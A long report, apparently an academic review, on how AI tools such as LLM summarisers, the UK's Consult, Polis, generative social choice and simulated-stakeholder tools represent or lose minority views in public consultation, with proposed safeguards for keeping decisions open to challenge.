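| Claude Sonnet 4, whole transcript | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two levels | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
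| GPT-5, whole transcript | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, two levels | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4, whole transcript | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, two levels | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

When given the whole transcript, Claude Sonnet 4 preserved far less of a middle speech than of the first one. GPT-5 had only a slight bias. The small models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left out many of the middle speakers. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the bias. The two-level method reduced it, although part of Claude's improvement came from covering the first speaker less well.

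One level of hierarchical summarising was not enough for the small models. With Phi-4, it raised the last speaker's score to about 0.55 but left the middle speaker's at 0.08, which made the bias worse. Anyone who adopts the method should therefore test the version and model they plan to use.

The two studies probably got different results on order because they measured different things. A debate summary needs to mention each speaker separately, but a summary of public comments can still include a common view from the middle of the pile if somebody near the top expressed it too. If only one person holds a view, the summary can't pick it up from another comment. Zhu and colleagues averaged over all opinions, so their test could have missed an order effect on the rare ones.

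Language made a smaller difference than speaking order. The Claude models represented English speeches better than those in other languages. Speeches in languages with few Wikipedia articles, which the researchers took as a sign of scarce training data, generally did worse. Hierarchical summarising rarely helped. These speeches were at a disadvantage even when the LLM worked from the official English translations. The translations may have lost some meaning, since the Parliament often translated through a third language. But the scoring software is also less reliable for less common languages, and the sample had few speeches in them, so some of the measured disadvantage may not be real.

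The Claude summaries represented left-of-centre parties better than others, as did Phi-4's once the hierarchical method stopped them from leaving out most of those who spoke in the middle of a debate. This was mainly because the summaries included more of what left-of-centre members said. They did not noticeably distort other parties' speeches more. Cunningham and colleagues allowed for speaking order but apparently not for language or speech length, so party politics may not explain all of the difference. Whatever the cause, right-of-centre members have reason to object when a summary leaves out their arguments.

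### Fifty thousand responses about water

The British government's tool, Consult, counts themes instead of writing a prose summary. The Incubator for AI, a team within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, developed it. Consult reads all the available answers to a question and proposes a list of themes. The policy team running the consultation can add, edit or remove themes. An LLM then assigns each answer to one or more of them. A dashboard shows how often each theme came up and lets officials read the original answers.

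DSIT's *Consult*, an official transparency record, states that the tool "does not make any policy decisions". That is formally true, but the choice of themes affects which objections officials notice. If a policy team merges "this will close my local clinic" into "concerns about access", the count no longer shows that anyone objected to losing a clinic. That team may also have written the proposal.

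Consult's best-known job was for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts took 22 hours to check the results. It adds that this helped speed up the government's decision to abolish Ofwat, the industry's economic regulator.

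The claim about speed is plausible but hard to verify. The call for evidence closed on 23 April 2025, and the Commission published its summary of responses 89 days later, on 21 July. Analysing a large consultation by hand can take months, so the tool may well have saved weeks. But the government doesn't estimate how much sooner the decision came, and the Commission still had to work out its recommendations. The government says experts used the time they saved to think about those recommendations. If so, the tool shortened the process without reducing the time spent on the recommendations, though experts may also have lost some of the reasoning that happens while reading responses.

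The Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114 responses, of which 48,345, or 96 percent, came through campaigns by groups such as 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage. The other 1,769 came directly, through the consultation website, by email or by post. Two of the campaigns, with 4,146 responses between them, did not follow the Commission's questionnaire, and the Commission considered them separately.

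The experts also cannot have checked every response, because 22 hours spread over 50,114 responses is less than two seconds each. When officials checked Consult's work on a later consultation, they took a median of 19 seconds per answer. At that pace, 22 hours would cover about 4,200 answers.

Policy experts individually analysed the long submissions that water companies, regulators and environmental groups sent in their own format. This makes sense because such documents contain more evidence and are hard to sort into a list of themes. But if a retired engineer had spotted the same fault as a water company and described it in a box on the website, that response would have received a theme label instead of an expert's individual analysis.

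Even when software finds a minority view, the people who write the report can leave it out. One question asked people to choose the outcome that mattered most to them, and 361 of those who selected "other" explained what they meant. The Commission listed the top five themes in their answers, from nationalisation, at 19 percent, down to regulation and accountability, at 9 percent. A theme that 25 people raised would not have made the list, even if Consult had counted it accurately. Outsiders would need the original responses to find such a theme. Hardy (2025), the responsible minister, told Parliament in *Independent Water Commission* that it was up to the Commission whether to publish them.

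### What the F1 score measures

The government's evidence that Consult is accurate rests mainly on the F1 score, which compares the tool's labels with a person's. It combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that the person agrees with, and recall is the share of the person's labels that the tool found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a reviewer thinks an answer expresses themes A and C, and Consult assigns only A. Its precision is 1 because the one label it assigned is right, and its recall is 0.5 because it found one of the two themes. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. A tool can't get a high F1 score by applying every label to every answer, because its precision would be low.

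For the water responses, Consult scored 0.79 against one group of expert reviewers and 0.82 against another. The two groups scored 0.74 against each other. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) reported a score of 0.76 for the tool on an earlier Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*. People often disagree about which theme an answer belongs to, so comparing the tool with a second person is fairer than demanding a perfect score.

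### Why 83 percent against 55 percent is misleading

The government also says that Consult agreed with one or both groups of experts almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time. But the tool had two chances to find a match, and each group had one. A third group of people who agreed with each of the first two 55 percent of the time, and with both at once 40 percent of the time, would agree with one or both 70 percent of the time (55 + 55 − 40) without being any better than the others.

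A fair comparison would use Consult's agreement with one group at a time. The government's two figures give a range for this, if "agreed" means that the labels were identical. Consult matched at least one group 83 percent of the time and neither group 17 percent of the time. The groups matched each other 55 percent of the time, so Consult must have matched both in between 38 percent (55 − 17) and 55 percent of cases. Adding this overlap to 83 and dividing by two gives its average agreement with a single group, which is between 60.5 and 69 percent. That is still higher than the 55 percent agreement between the groups, but Consult's lead shrinks from 28 points to between 5.5 and 14.

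The way people checked the labels may account for some of what remains. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed answers. They saw Consult's labels first and changed any they thought were wrong. If two people start from the same labels and each independently changes 30 percent of them, the tool will match each person 70 percent of the time. The two people will match each other on the 49 percent of answers they both left alone, plus any where they made the same change. The tool would probably still have the higher agreement rate even if every change was an improvement. People in a hurry may also accept a label they would not have chosen themselves.

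The benefits evaluation shows how much the score depends on the review. On answers that came through a campaign website, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In a later round on the same kind of answers, with one reviewer per answer, it scored 0.86. The team had asked policy experts for feedback on the themes between rounds, which may explain some of the increase. This matters for the water review because nearly all of its responses came through campaigns.

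A better test would have people label the answers without seeing the tool's output. The UK's Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute did this for a similar system, and also ran a trial in which reviewers could see and amend its labels.

### How a rare theme can vanish from the score

Even a fair F1 score can hide the loss of a minority view. Suppose people have applied 1,000 correct labels to a set of answers, 20 of them for a rare theme. If two systems each apply 1,000 labels and get 800 right, both have an F1 score of 0.8, though one may have missed all 20 labels for the rare theme.

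| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare labels found, out of 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Other labels found, out of 980 | 784 | 800 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Overall F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 averaged over ten themes | 0.80 | 0.73 |

System 2 missed everyone who raised the rare theme but got 16 more correct labels on common themes, so the two systems have the same overall score. The last row averages the F1 scores of the individual themes, assuming nine common themes of equal size and one rare one. System 2 scores zero on the rare theme, which lowers its average to 0.73.

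The Incubator for AI used a third method in the benefits evaluation. It calculated F1 for each answer and averaged the scores, so that long answers with many themes would not dominate the result. This is reasonable, but it doesn't protect rare themes. If every answer in the example has one correct label and the system gives it one label, each answer scores either 1 or 0, and both systems again average 0.80. If the rare theme appears beside a common one, a system that finds only the common one still gets 0.67 for that answer. The water scores probably come from the same method, since the same team produced them a few months earlier.

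The team's other main check has a similar limitation. The team ranked the themes from most to least common before and after people corrected the labels, and found that themes moved by half a place on average. It left out themes that applied to less than 5 percent of the answers to a question, because a small change in their numbers could move them many places. In a set of 5,000 answers, a theme that 240 people raised would be left out.

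Consult's errors also seem to be unevenly spread. In the benefits consultation, reviewers added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498, so the tool missed themes about three times as often as it applied them wrongly. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, by the same team, reports that reviewers' changes in Scotland were concentrated on a few themes. The team sees this as good news because staff can find and fix difficult themes early. But staff can do so only if they look at each theme separately, and neither account makes clear whether the difficult themes were rare.

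The Incubator for AI checked whether Consult worked less well for disabled people. Consult's average F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who did not. This is good evidence against bias by disability status, but the check did not compare unusual views with common ones. Disabled people may well hold the majority view in a consultation on disability benefits.

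### Compared with what?

Human analysts miss things too. In the benefits consultation, two reviewers gave an answer identical labels only 65 percent of the time, even when they had the same starting point. Reviewers also get tired, and may read the thousandth answer about sewage less carefully than the first.

Analysts also usually draw up their themes from a sample, while Consult uses all the responses it has. Suppose ten people out of 50,000 raise an objection that nobody else raises. If analysts read 500 responses to decide on the themes, they have about a 10 percent chance of seeing any of the ten. They may notice the objection when they read the rest, but by then they already have a list of themes and many responses to get through. Software that processes every response will at least process the objection, but because it is meant to find common themes, it may still not list the objection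 as one.

The strongest argument for Consult is that responses might otherwise go unread. According to the Incubator, analysing one consultation by hand can cost up to £100,000 and take months. A department without that money may delay the work or skim the responses, and rare views would hardly fare better than they do in an AI summary. Members of the public seem open to using the tool. In Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report*, 144 people discussed how Consult works and what its risks are, and 67 percent then agreed that it would benefit the consultation process.

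But finding the most common themes, which helps a department see how many people dislike a proposal, is only part of what a consultation is for. The department may also want to know whether the proposal contains a mistake, and only one response may point it out. US agencies have to respond to significant comments even if only one person made them, so a tool like SweetREX, which groups comments by argument, could cause legal trouble by losing one.

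Consult's reviewers could mark an answer "none of the above" when it made a real point that no theme covered, and they did so for 4.5 percent of the 70,738 answers they checked in the main round. The Incubator took this as a sign that the list had not missed any common theme, and it was probably right. But that is still about 3,200 answers, and the software could not use the label. If no person checks an answer that raises an unforeseen objection, the software gives it either the nearest available theme or no theme.

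The Incubator plans to offer Consult more widely in 2027. If the software set such answers aside for people to read, 3,200 of them would take about 53 hours at a minute each. The government expects the tool to save 75,000 days of work a year.

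## Can AI tools show disagreement instead of resolving it?

Several AI tools are designed to show officials how people disagree, which is hard to see in a single group statement or a count of common themes. Polis sorts voters into camps, generative social choice produces a set of rival statements, and other tools present the views of people who are absent from the discussion. These tools preserve some disputes, but small or scattered minorities can still drop out of the results, and no tool can make a government respond to the disputes that remain.

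### How Polis maps opinion

Polis is open-source software for consulting large numbers of people. The organiser writes opening statements on a question, typically about two dozen. Participants see statements one at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements of up to 140 characters but can't reply to anyone else's. This prevents most quarrels, but it also stops people from answering an argument.

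Polis stores the votes in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty because few people vote on everything. Grossi (2026) explains in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the two directions in which people's votes differ most. Polis plots people on a map along these two directions and divides them into groups that lie close together. Grossi notes that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and that this way of forming groups is not obviously a sound choice for supporting deliberation.

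Polis then highlights two kinds of statement. A statement represents a group if the group's members are much more likely than everyone else to vote a certain way on it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* defines a "group informed consensus" as a statement that people both inside and outside any given group would probably approve of. The table shows the effect of requiring approval from both, using invented percentages for a group of 800 people and a group of 200.

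| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber should be exempt from taxi rules | 95% | 10% | 78% |
| Every driver should insure passengers | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| The city should run its own ride app | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A headcount would rank the first statement highest. Polis would present it as typical of the larger group and highlight the second as common ground, so the 800 cannot decide by numbers alone what they share with the 200. But the 50 people who want a city-run app are spread across both groups, and their statement neither unites the groups nor distinguishes them. Polis therefore leaves it out of the highlights, even though nobody has answered it.

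### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis is in vTaiwan, a consultation process that began in 2014. Hsiao, Lin and colleagues describe it in *vTaiwan* as bringing citizens and government together, online and in person, to reach "rough consensus" and write national digital legislation. In the summer of 2015, participants considered whether UberX, Uber's cheaper service, should have to follow the same laws as taxi companies. According to the instructions on vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, the system was for finding diverse groups and the opinions they shared, not for counting heads.

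Moats and Tseng's *Sorting a Public* reconstructs the month day by day and counts 1,737 participants, who cast 47,539 votes on 196 comments. The average participant cast about 27 votes, covering roughly one comment in seven. Two other sources report higher participation. The *vTaiwan project (info) page* from g0v, the civic hackers who helped build the process, gives a figure of more than 4,000 people, and Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation* gives more than 4,500.

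Polis found four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two on the third. Its developers later described the final two as for and against Uber. These labels hid a lot of overlap. Many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked its cheap service, and many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted it to insure passengers and obey local rules. New comments became simple praise or criticism of Uber shortly after the number of groups fell to two. Moats and Tseng suspect that showing people two camps hardened the division, but admit that the voting may already have been moving toward two camps. Their own map leaves out negative votes, so it probably makes opinion look less divided than it was.

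A human moderator also shaped the result. Early on, several participants complained that Uber was already breaking the law and that the government should simply enforce it. The moderator deleted four of these comments, possibly because they were too long. A shorter version, which the moderator probably wrote, added that citizens did not need to express opinions on the matter. It received more negative votes than any other comment. The participants who made the original complaint objected to holding the consultation at all, but Polis could record their objection only as an unpopular opinion within it.

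vTaiwan did not leave the decision to the software. *Conversation Networks* (2025) stresses that discussions before Polis help produce good statements, and that meetings afterwards turn the statements with support across groups into practical recommendations. For Uber, there was a two-hour public meeting, and Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that its proposals went into a draft bill. The transport ministry revised several clauses of the relevant rules. Then, in December 2016, the legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport from T$150,000 to T$25 million, or about $780,000. Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016) describes the amendment as targeting Uber. Both groups had wanted Uber to obey Taiwanese rules, so the fine did not plainly contradict them, but a company that had read only the friendly consensus statements would have been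 surprised by it.

By the end of February 2018, vTaiwan had discussed 26 cases, and g0v says that 80 percent of them led to "some decisive government action". This is the organisers' own count, and the phrase could cover anything from a new statute to a minor ruling. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, says vTaiwan deliberately focused on issues with an online component, such as internet sales of regulated goods. vTaiwan's record is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a dispute over pensions or abortion.

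vTaiwan was still using Polis in December 2024, for a workshop on regulating AI. Organisers used ChatGPT to describe the opinion groups, and participants then discussed the statements that divided them. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that discussion reduced polarisation overall, but that one statement still scored 0.95 on the researchers' polarisation index afterwards. Publishing that figure is useful in itself, since it tells officials that an hour of talking did not make the dispute go away.

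### What fades from the map

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations, mostly from the past decade. The software can report between two and five groups, and it found two in 85 of the 114 conversations with a reported number. Each time Polis recalculates the groups, it starts from the previous result, so the outcome depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards. Neither number is the correct one, but a minister who hears that the public has split into two camps should know that the software might have found four and could not have found one.

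Polis also chooses which statements people see, and in most years its formula has strongly favoured agreement. The software estimates a statement's agreement rate as (*A* + 1)/(*S* + 2), where *S* is the number of people who responded and *A* is the number who agreed. A statement with ten agreements and no other responses gets 11/12, which is 11 times the 1/12 given to a statement with ten disagreements. The software then squares the score, so the first statement is 121 times as likely to come up next, other things being equal. After 30 unanimous votes on each, it is 961 times as likely. A statement that the first few voters dislike may therefore never reach the people who would have supported it. The formula does give extra weight to statements that separate the groups, which helps a minority large enough to form its own group.

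This routing did not affect the Uber consultation, because Polis showed statements at random until January 2018. A bug made the choice random again between March 2025 and July 2026, and Gelauff suggests using it as a natural experiment to test the formula's effect. About 82 percent of statements get more agreement than disagreement, and nobody yet knows how much the formula contributes to this. People may simply prefer to write things that others will accept.

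In the typical open-ended conversation, organisers also rejected 30 percent of submitted statements without telling the participants who wrote them.

Finally, the map shows quick reactions. The median participant spent about four minutes voting, and fewer than one in ten came back for a second session. People can record an opinion they already hold in that time, but they need longer to form one, which is a good reason to keep the meetings that vTaiwan holds before and after the voting.

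### What a slate of statements guarantees

Polis can highlight only what participants have written. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses an LLM to write new statements, but produces a slate of several instead of one that everybody can accept. Each statement expresses a whole viewpoint, and the slate comes with a mathematical guarantee about who gets represented.

The guarantee protects like-minded groups at least as large as the number of people divided by the number of statements. With 100 people and five statements, the minimum is 20. If 20 people would all rate some possible statement "excellent" or better, the method must match at least one of them to a statement that he or she rates that highly. A like-minded group of 15 is too small to be protected. The guarantee covers only one member of the group, but if the 20 think alike, a statement that satisfies one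 of them will usually satisfy the others.

The method works in rounds:

1. The LLM looks for the statement that 20 of the remaining people would rate most highly, judging each possible 20 by its least satisfied member.
2. The software matches that statement to the 20 people who like it best and sets them aside.
3. It repeats the process with everyone else until it has five statements.

To prove this, suppose 20 people would all rate some statement "excellent". At the start of the first round in which the software sets any of them aside, all 20 are still available, so the LLM could choose their statement. If it chooses a different one, that statement's own 20 supporters must rate it at least as highly. Everyone set aside in that round, including at least one of the original 20, therefore has a statement they consider "excellent" or better.

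This guarantee assumes that the LLM always finds the best statement and predicts ratings correctly. A 2025 follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, proves a weaker guarantee for an LLM that is only approximately right.

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion policy, using GPT-4o. They surveyed 100 US residents and produced five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, possibly with exceptions, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

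The number is impressive for such a divisive subject, but the elaborate method may have contributed little to it. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the responses and asked for five statements, 78 people were equally satisfied, and chance could explain the difference of six people. The simple version lacks any guarantee, though, and it left larger groups dissatisfied. The researchers counted people who rated the same missing statement "exceptionally" and the one they got lower. They found nine such people with the simple version, compared with at most five with the elaborate method.

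Those five people wanted abortion to be a crime in all cases. The method did not guarantee them a statement on the slate, because they were fewer than 20. Guaranteeing one to a group of five would have required a slate of 20 statements, which a reader might reasonably not finish. In a consultation with 50,000 responses, guaranteeing a statement for an objection that only ten people raised would take 5,000 statements. The method is therefore good for describing the main sides in a dispute but poor for finding the one response that points out a mistake.

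The slate method does have an advantage over Polis, because everyone can know the threshold beforehand and check whether the slate meets it. Fish and colleagues propose that participants vote on each other's statements alongside the slate, and that organisers reject the slate if the votes on any of those statements show that a large enough group was left out. Dissenters would then have a precise ground for challenging the slate, though they would need time to find one another and vote. An earlier trial by Venkat, which Gelauff describes, also supports this approach, because people felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method than by one from Polis.

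### Speaking for people who are absent

Polis and a slate of statements can represent only people who take part. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried using an LLM to speak for people who were absent. They tested the tool at a three-day assembly where 19 undergraduates discussed how their university should cut its carbon emissions. The students had volunteered, so most already cared about the subject, and no staff or local residents took part.

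Four small groups of students spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts while the tool transcribed what they said. GPT-4o then generated three fictional people whom the decision might affect, each with a name, job, income and life story. At least one had to have little interest in sustainability. The students picked one character and read what that person would dispute and what the conversation had missed. The tool could also write a question for the experts on the character's behalf.

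Students rated the tool 6.2 out of 7 for sparking discussion of missing perspectives, and one described the results as "blind spots on demand". A character who owned a small business led two groups to ask the experts what the university's policies would cost local firms. But most of the tool's questions never reached the panel, and students complained that they were too general or repeated what the group already had. Students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but the tool may not have caused this, because they had spent the day in other discussions and Fulay and Roy had no control group.

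One student feared that the tool could stifle diverse voices by becoming "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". The trial gives grounds for this fear. A common character was a member of the university's facilities staff, who the students agreed would know where the campus wasted energy. Real facilities staff worked on the same campus and could have answered follow-up questions and objected if they were misrepresented. Nobody asked them, or any local business owner, whether the invented views were accurate. It would be safer to use the tool to decide whom to invite next.

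In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewer spoke to 90 US residents about the minimum wage and about whether companies should hire domestic applicants first. Users of Agora write a policy, and an LLM predicts how strongly each interviewee would support it. Users can click on a person's picture to hear clips from the interview, then revise the policy and see how the predictions change. Agora is meant to teach people how to find consensus.

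The researchers randomly assigned 44 students to either the full version or one that showed only the predicted support, without names, voices or reasons. Students with the full version rated their understanding of other people's views at 5.6 out of seven, compared with 4.7 for the others. Their policies also acknowledged other perspectives more often, scoring 0.59 compared with 0.31 on a scale from zero to one. Yet both groups ended with about the same predicted support, 70 to 75 percent.

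Students without the voices reached that level partly by being vague. One described adding words that would "mask the meaning" of a policy. Some students with the full version also noticed that saying less seemed to work better. An official could not have told from the final percentages alone which students had listened to the voices.

The students complained mainly that they could not see why the score moved. One added a subsidy for small businesses and found that the model "acted like it never existed", and another asked to see inside the "black box". They were right to be suspicious, because nobody knows how accurate the model's predictions were for the students' revised policies, which the interviewees never saw. Its predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions 82 percent of the time, but only on the two original policies.

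### A party that took up the minority's view

Team Mirai, a new Japanese party, used a chatbot to find out what voters thought of its proposals before the 2026 lower-house election. Wichers reports that the chatbot answered more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions. Many voters wanted relief from rising prices, and other parties were promising to cut the consumption tax. But a significant minority doubted that a tax cut was the right solution, partly because the tax pays for social programmes. Team Mirai decided to represent this minority. It won 11 seats and almost seven percent of the vote, more than double what it had aimed for.

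This doesn't show that the chatbot won the seats. An ordinary opinion poll could have found the same minority, and the people who talk to a new party's chatbot are hardly a random sample. After listening, the party chose a side on the tax cut, defended it in public and let voters judge it, rather than looking for wording that supporters and opponents could both accept. Agonistic democrats think politics should work this way. Eleven members can't stop a tax cut that larger parties want, but they can speak for its opponents and continue to do so after the vote.

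The chatbot had limits that its users could not see. The party published some of its code, which contained a list of "NG words" ("no good"), blocked terms that restricted what the chatbot would say on some issues. The chatbot ran on Claude, so Anthropic's rules for that model also applied. It is unclear whether the party knew about the word restrictions. Publishing the code let outsiders find the list and object to it. But a voter who raised a blocked subject during the campaign might have received an evasive answer, and the party might never have learned that anyone cared about the subject.

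Voters who consulted a general chatbot could get advice distorted in a different way. Wichers describes a test by Sho Miyazaki and Andrew Hall in which five leading chatbots consistently recommended the Japanese Communist Party to simulated left-leaning voters, even when more moderate parties held similar positions. The chatbots could read the party's website and newspaper, but most major Japanese news outlets had blocked the chatbots' access.

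### Do these tools neutralise conflict?

Some critics share Farrell and Han's view that politics should work through organised groups instead of collected individual opinions, and they think a better display of disagreement doesn't address this. A tenant who votes on 30 statements contributes data, but a tenants' union can also refuse to sign, call a rent strike or support another party.

Moats and Tseng retell a Danish case that supports their argument. Two researchers helped a municipality consult residents about the future of its schools. They asked residents to tag their comments with topics, then mapped which topics appeared together. Unionised teachers flooded the page with posts attacking the consultation itself. On the map, their protest appeared as one more cluster of topics among requests for better local services. The map accurately showed that the teachers had commented, but it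 didn't show that the people who would have to carry out the policy were rejecting the process.

Critics have also targeted the European Commission's citizens' panels. In 2023, the Commission brought together randomly selected citizens for one panel on virtual worlds and another on studying and training abroad. For one session on virtual worlds, organisers gave participants virtual-reality goggles and built a virtual setting, but the discussion took place almost entirely on ordinary video calls. Critics who observed the panels thought the equipment mostly created obstacles for older and less technical participants, and that the final recommendations were very friendly to business.

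At the other panel, organisers used an image generator to make portraits of people the policy was meant to help. Several portraits showed women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panel. This is what the student feared could happen with the Empty Chair. Palomo Hernández, who criticised the Habermas Machine for requiring agreement, has used the term "participatory-washing" for exercises that mainly persuade the public that an institution has acted democratically.

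The critics want to connect consultations to parties, unions and social movements, which can keep up pressure after a panel ends. They also object to relying on tools owned by a few large technology companies. Their case is strongest where a panel takes the place of negotiation with organised groups. It is weaker as an objection to the software, because the Commission could have run the same panels without it and still ignored the unions. Organised groups also leave people out. In Taiwan, taxi companies and Uber could lobby the transport ministry themselves, but passengers who wanted cheap rides and proper insurance had no obvious organisation to join. Parties can also use AI tools, as Team Mirai does.

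Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that AI could facilitate deliberation among thousands of people at little extra cost by translating, summarising and moderating. Good deliberation needs trained facilitators, so it usually reaches a few hundred people at most, while mass consultations collect opinions without letting participants respond to each other. They set four conditions: AI should preserve people's ability to decide for themselves, encourage respect, give everyone an equal chance to be heard, and support active citizens instead of replacing them.

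They also accept much of the argument for protective slowness. They write that deliberation is "inherently slow" because people need time to understand others and change their minds. AI should therefore make information easier to reach without trying to speed up the thinking. They want its help to be optional and want it to offer several possibilities instead of a single recommendation.

Enríquez and colleagues prefer that AI discover agreement among positions people have already written, rather than generate a consensus for them. By this standard, Polis is safer than the Habermas Machine. The distinction is useful because people can recognise and defend their own words, but it does not settle which tool serves minorities better. In Taiwan, a moderator reworded some of the statements on which Polis then found agreement. A generated slate, meanwhile, can guarantee a group of 20 a statement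 even if none of its members writes well.

Enríquez and colleagues reply to sceptics who fear rule by algorithm that the real choice is between AI designed for deliberation and AI designed to hold people's attention. But governments have other choices, such as paying for more human facilitators or negotiating with a union. The reply also assumes that designers can recognise good deliberation. Enríquez and colleagues count it as a success when a chatbot's questions lead people to less extreme positions, and they list "consensus formation" among the things researchers should measure. A tool that scored well on both could still have failed the five people in the abortion study who wanted a total ban.

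## Which design choices keep decisions open to challenge and reversal?

In the abortion study, the slate left out the view of five people. They would have needed a way to object before any official relied on the slate and, if the decision still went against them, a later chance to reopen it. Some safeguards that could help are features of the software, while others are part of the surrounding procedure or the resulting law. Researchers have barely tested the newest safeguards. Older ones, such as expiry dates, have a long record, much of it disappointing.

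### Letting a group fail to agree

The stopping rule suggested for the Habermas Machine would prevent manufactured agreement by withholding any statement that too few members endorsed. The threshold might be private endorsement by four out of five members.

Nobody seems to have tested such a rule, but the machine's results suggest that it would often matter. In one set, about six in ten groups still had someone on the other side of the question after mediation. Some of those dissenters may have been happy with the wording, so the rule should count endorsements of the text rather than answers to the original question.

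The drawback is that some groups will give up on a dispute they could have settled in another round. If the rule requires unanimity, one stubborn member can also block everyone else. Organisers can get around the rule by lowering the threshold after they have seen the opinions, so they should have to set the threshold before anyone writes an opinion.

Publishing dissents beside the statement protects the minority when a statement passes, because an official cannot present a four-to-one text as unanimous. Appeal courts have long published dissenting opinions, which do not change the outcome for the parties but give later lawyers an argument to start from. In the voting-age example, the fifth member's point about 16-year-olds who work and pay tax would appear under the statement in that member's own words.

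Publication may not satisfy dissenters, however. In the experiment on unequal groups, junior members whose objections were passed on by an AI felt marginalised if their colleagues disregarded the messages. A published dissent that nobody answers could have the same effect. Whoever commissioned the statement should therefore have to reply to dissenters, as US agencies must reply to significant comments. Writing the replies would be the main expense. Publication can also reveal who dissented in a small group, and an organiser who dislikes the dissents can put them in an annex that few people open.

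### Links and corrections

A summary can link each of its claims to the responses behind it, so that readers can catch exaggerations. These links do little to reveal omissions, because no claim links to a response that the software ignored. Readers also need to be able to look up a response and see which claims draw on it, and to get a list of the responses that no claim draws on.

Weinberg imagines a state that receives 15,000 responses about health care in English, Spanish and Mandarin. Many Spanish speakers worry about undocumented residents' access to care, but the summary puts this concern under "access and affordability". If each response were linked to its label, those people could see how theirs had been classified and object. The studies that found weaker coverage of minority views show why such a check is needed, but they did not test whether links would help. Publishing the original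 responses would also mean removing personal details from thousands of them. A private lookup for each respondent would take less work. Officials could defeat either approach by using labels so broad that every response fits one.

Weinberg wants organisers to return AI summaries to participants for checking and correction before decision-makers see them, and wants a form of redress for people the summaries misrepresent. The evidence suggests that checking works best as a routine part of the process, and a right to correct summaries will probably get little use if people have to come back on their own to check them. Everyone in the Habermas Machine experiments had a turn to criticise the draft, and people preferred the revised statement about two thirds of the time. On Habermolt, where users had to choose to check their agent's work, fewer than one in ten revised an opinion.

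In a large consultation, organisers could ask a random sample of respondents to check how the software had labelled their responses. If 500 of 50,000 respondents checked and 25 reported a mistake, the true error rate would probably be between 3 and 7 percent. But the sample would most likely include none of the ten people who raised a rare objection, so everyone else would need the right to check too. These checks could add weeks to the consultation. A campaign could abuse the process by telling thousands of supporters to complain, and officials could make it worthless by inviting corrections after the minister had decided.

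### Slowing the tool down on purpose

Some designers make a tool deliberately awkward to use. Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, call this "meaningful frictions" and tried it in 2024 with about 70 people at workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin. Participants discussed how the European Union could make changes to the labour market fair as AI spreads. They could consult a chatbot as an expert, but the group had to agree on each question before a facilitator typed it in. This made people argue about what they were really asking, when they might otherwise have gone straight to solutions.

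Participants could see the chatbot's 30 sources, and they objected to different ones. The Kraków group dismissed material from government agencies, while the Madrid group was wary of the news media. A quiz also sorted each participant into one of eight political types, which affected how the chatbot framed its answers. Many participants criticised the types as crude and polarising, whereas people profiled by ordinary websites seldom get the chance to object.

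These results come from field notes and interviews with the facilitators, and there were no comparison groups. The workshops had no decision to make, half the Brussels participants came from policymaking bodies, and everyone had set the time aside. Friction is a greater burden when people are fitting a consultation around a job. It can also fail if one confident person writes the group's question and the rest agree to it so they can move on.

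### Putting AI use on the record

Disclosure also keeps decisions open to challenge, because opponents cannot contest AI reasoning they never see. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher recommends that officials who review an LLM's output also see the prompts, because a prompt can lead the model to a conclusion. Publishing the prompts with the proposed rule would let outsiders check for this too. Only a records request revealed that SweetREX's instructions to the model and to its human reviewers used different tests.

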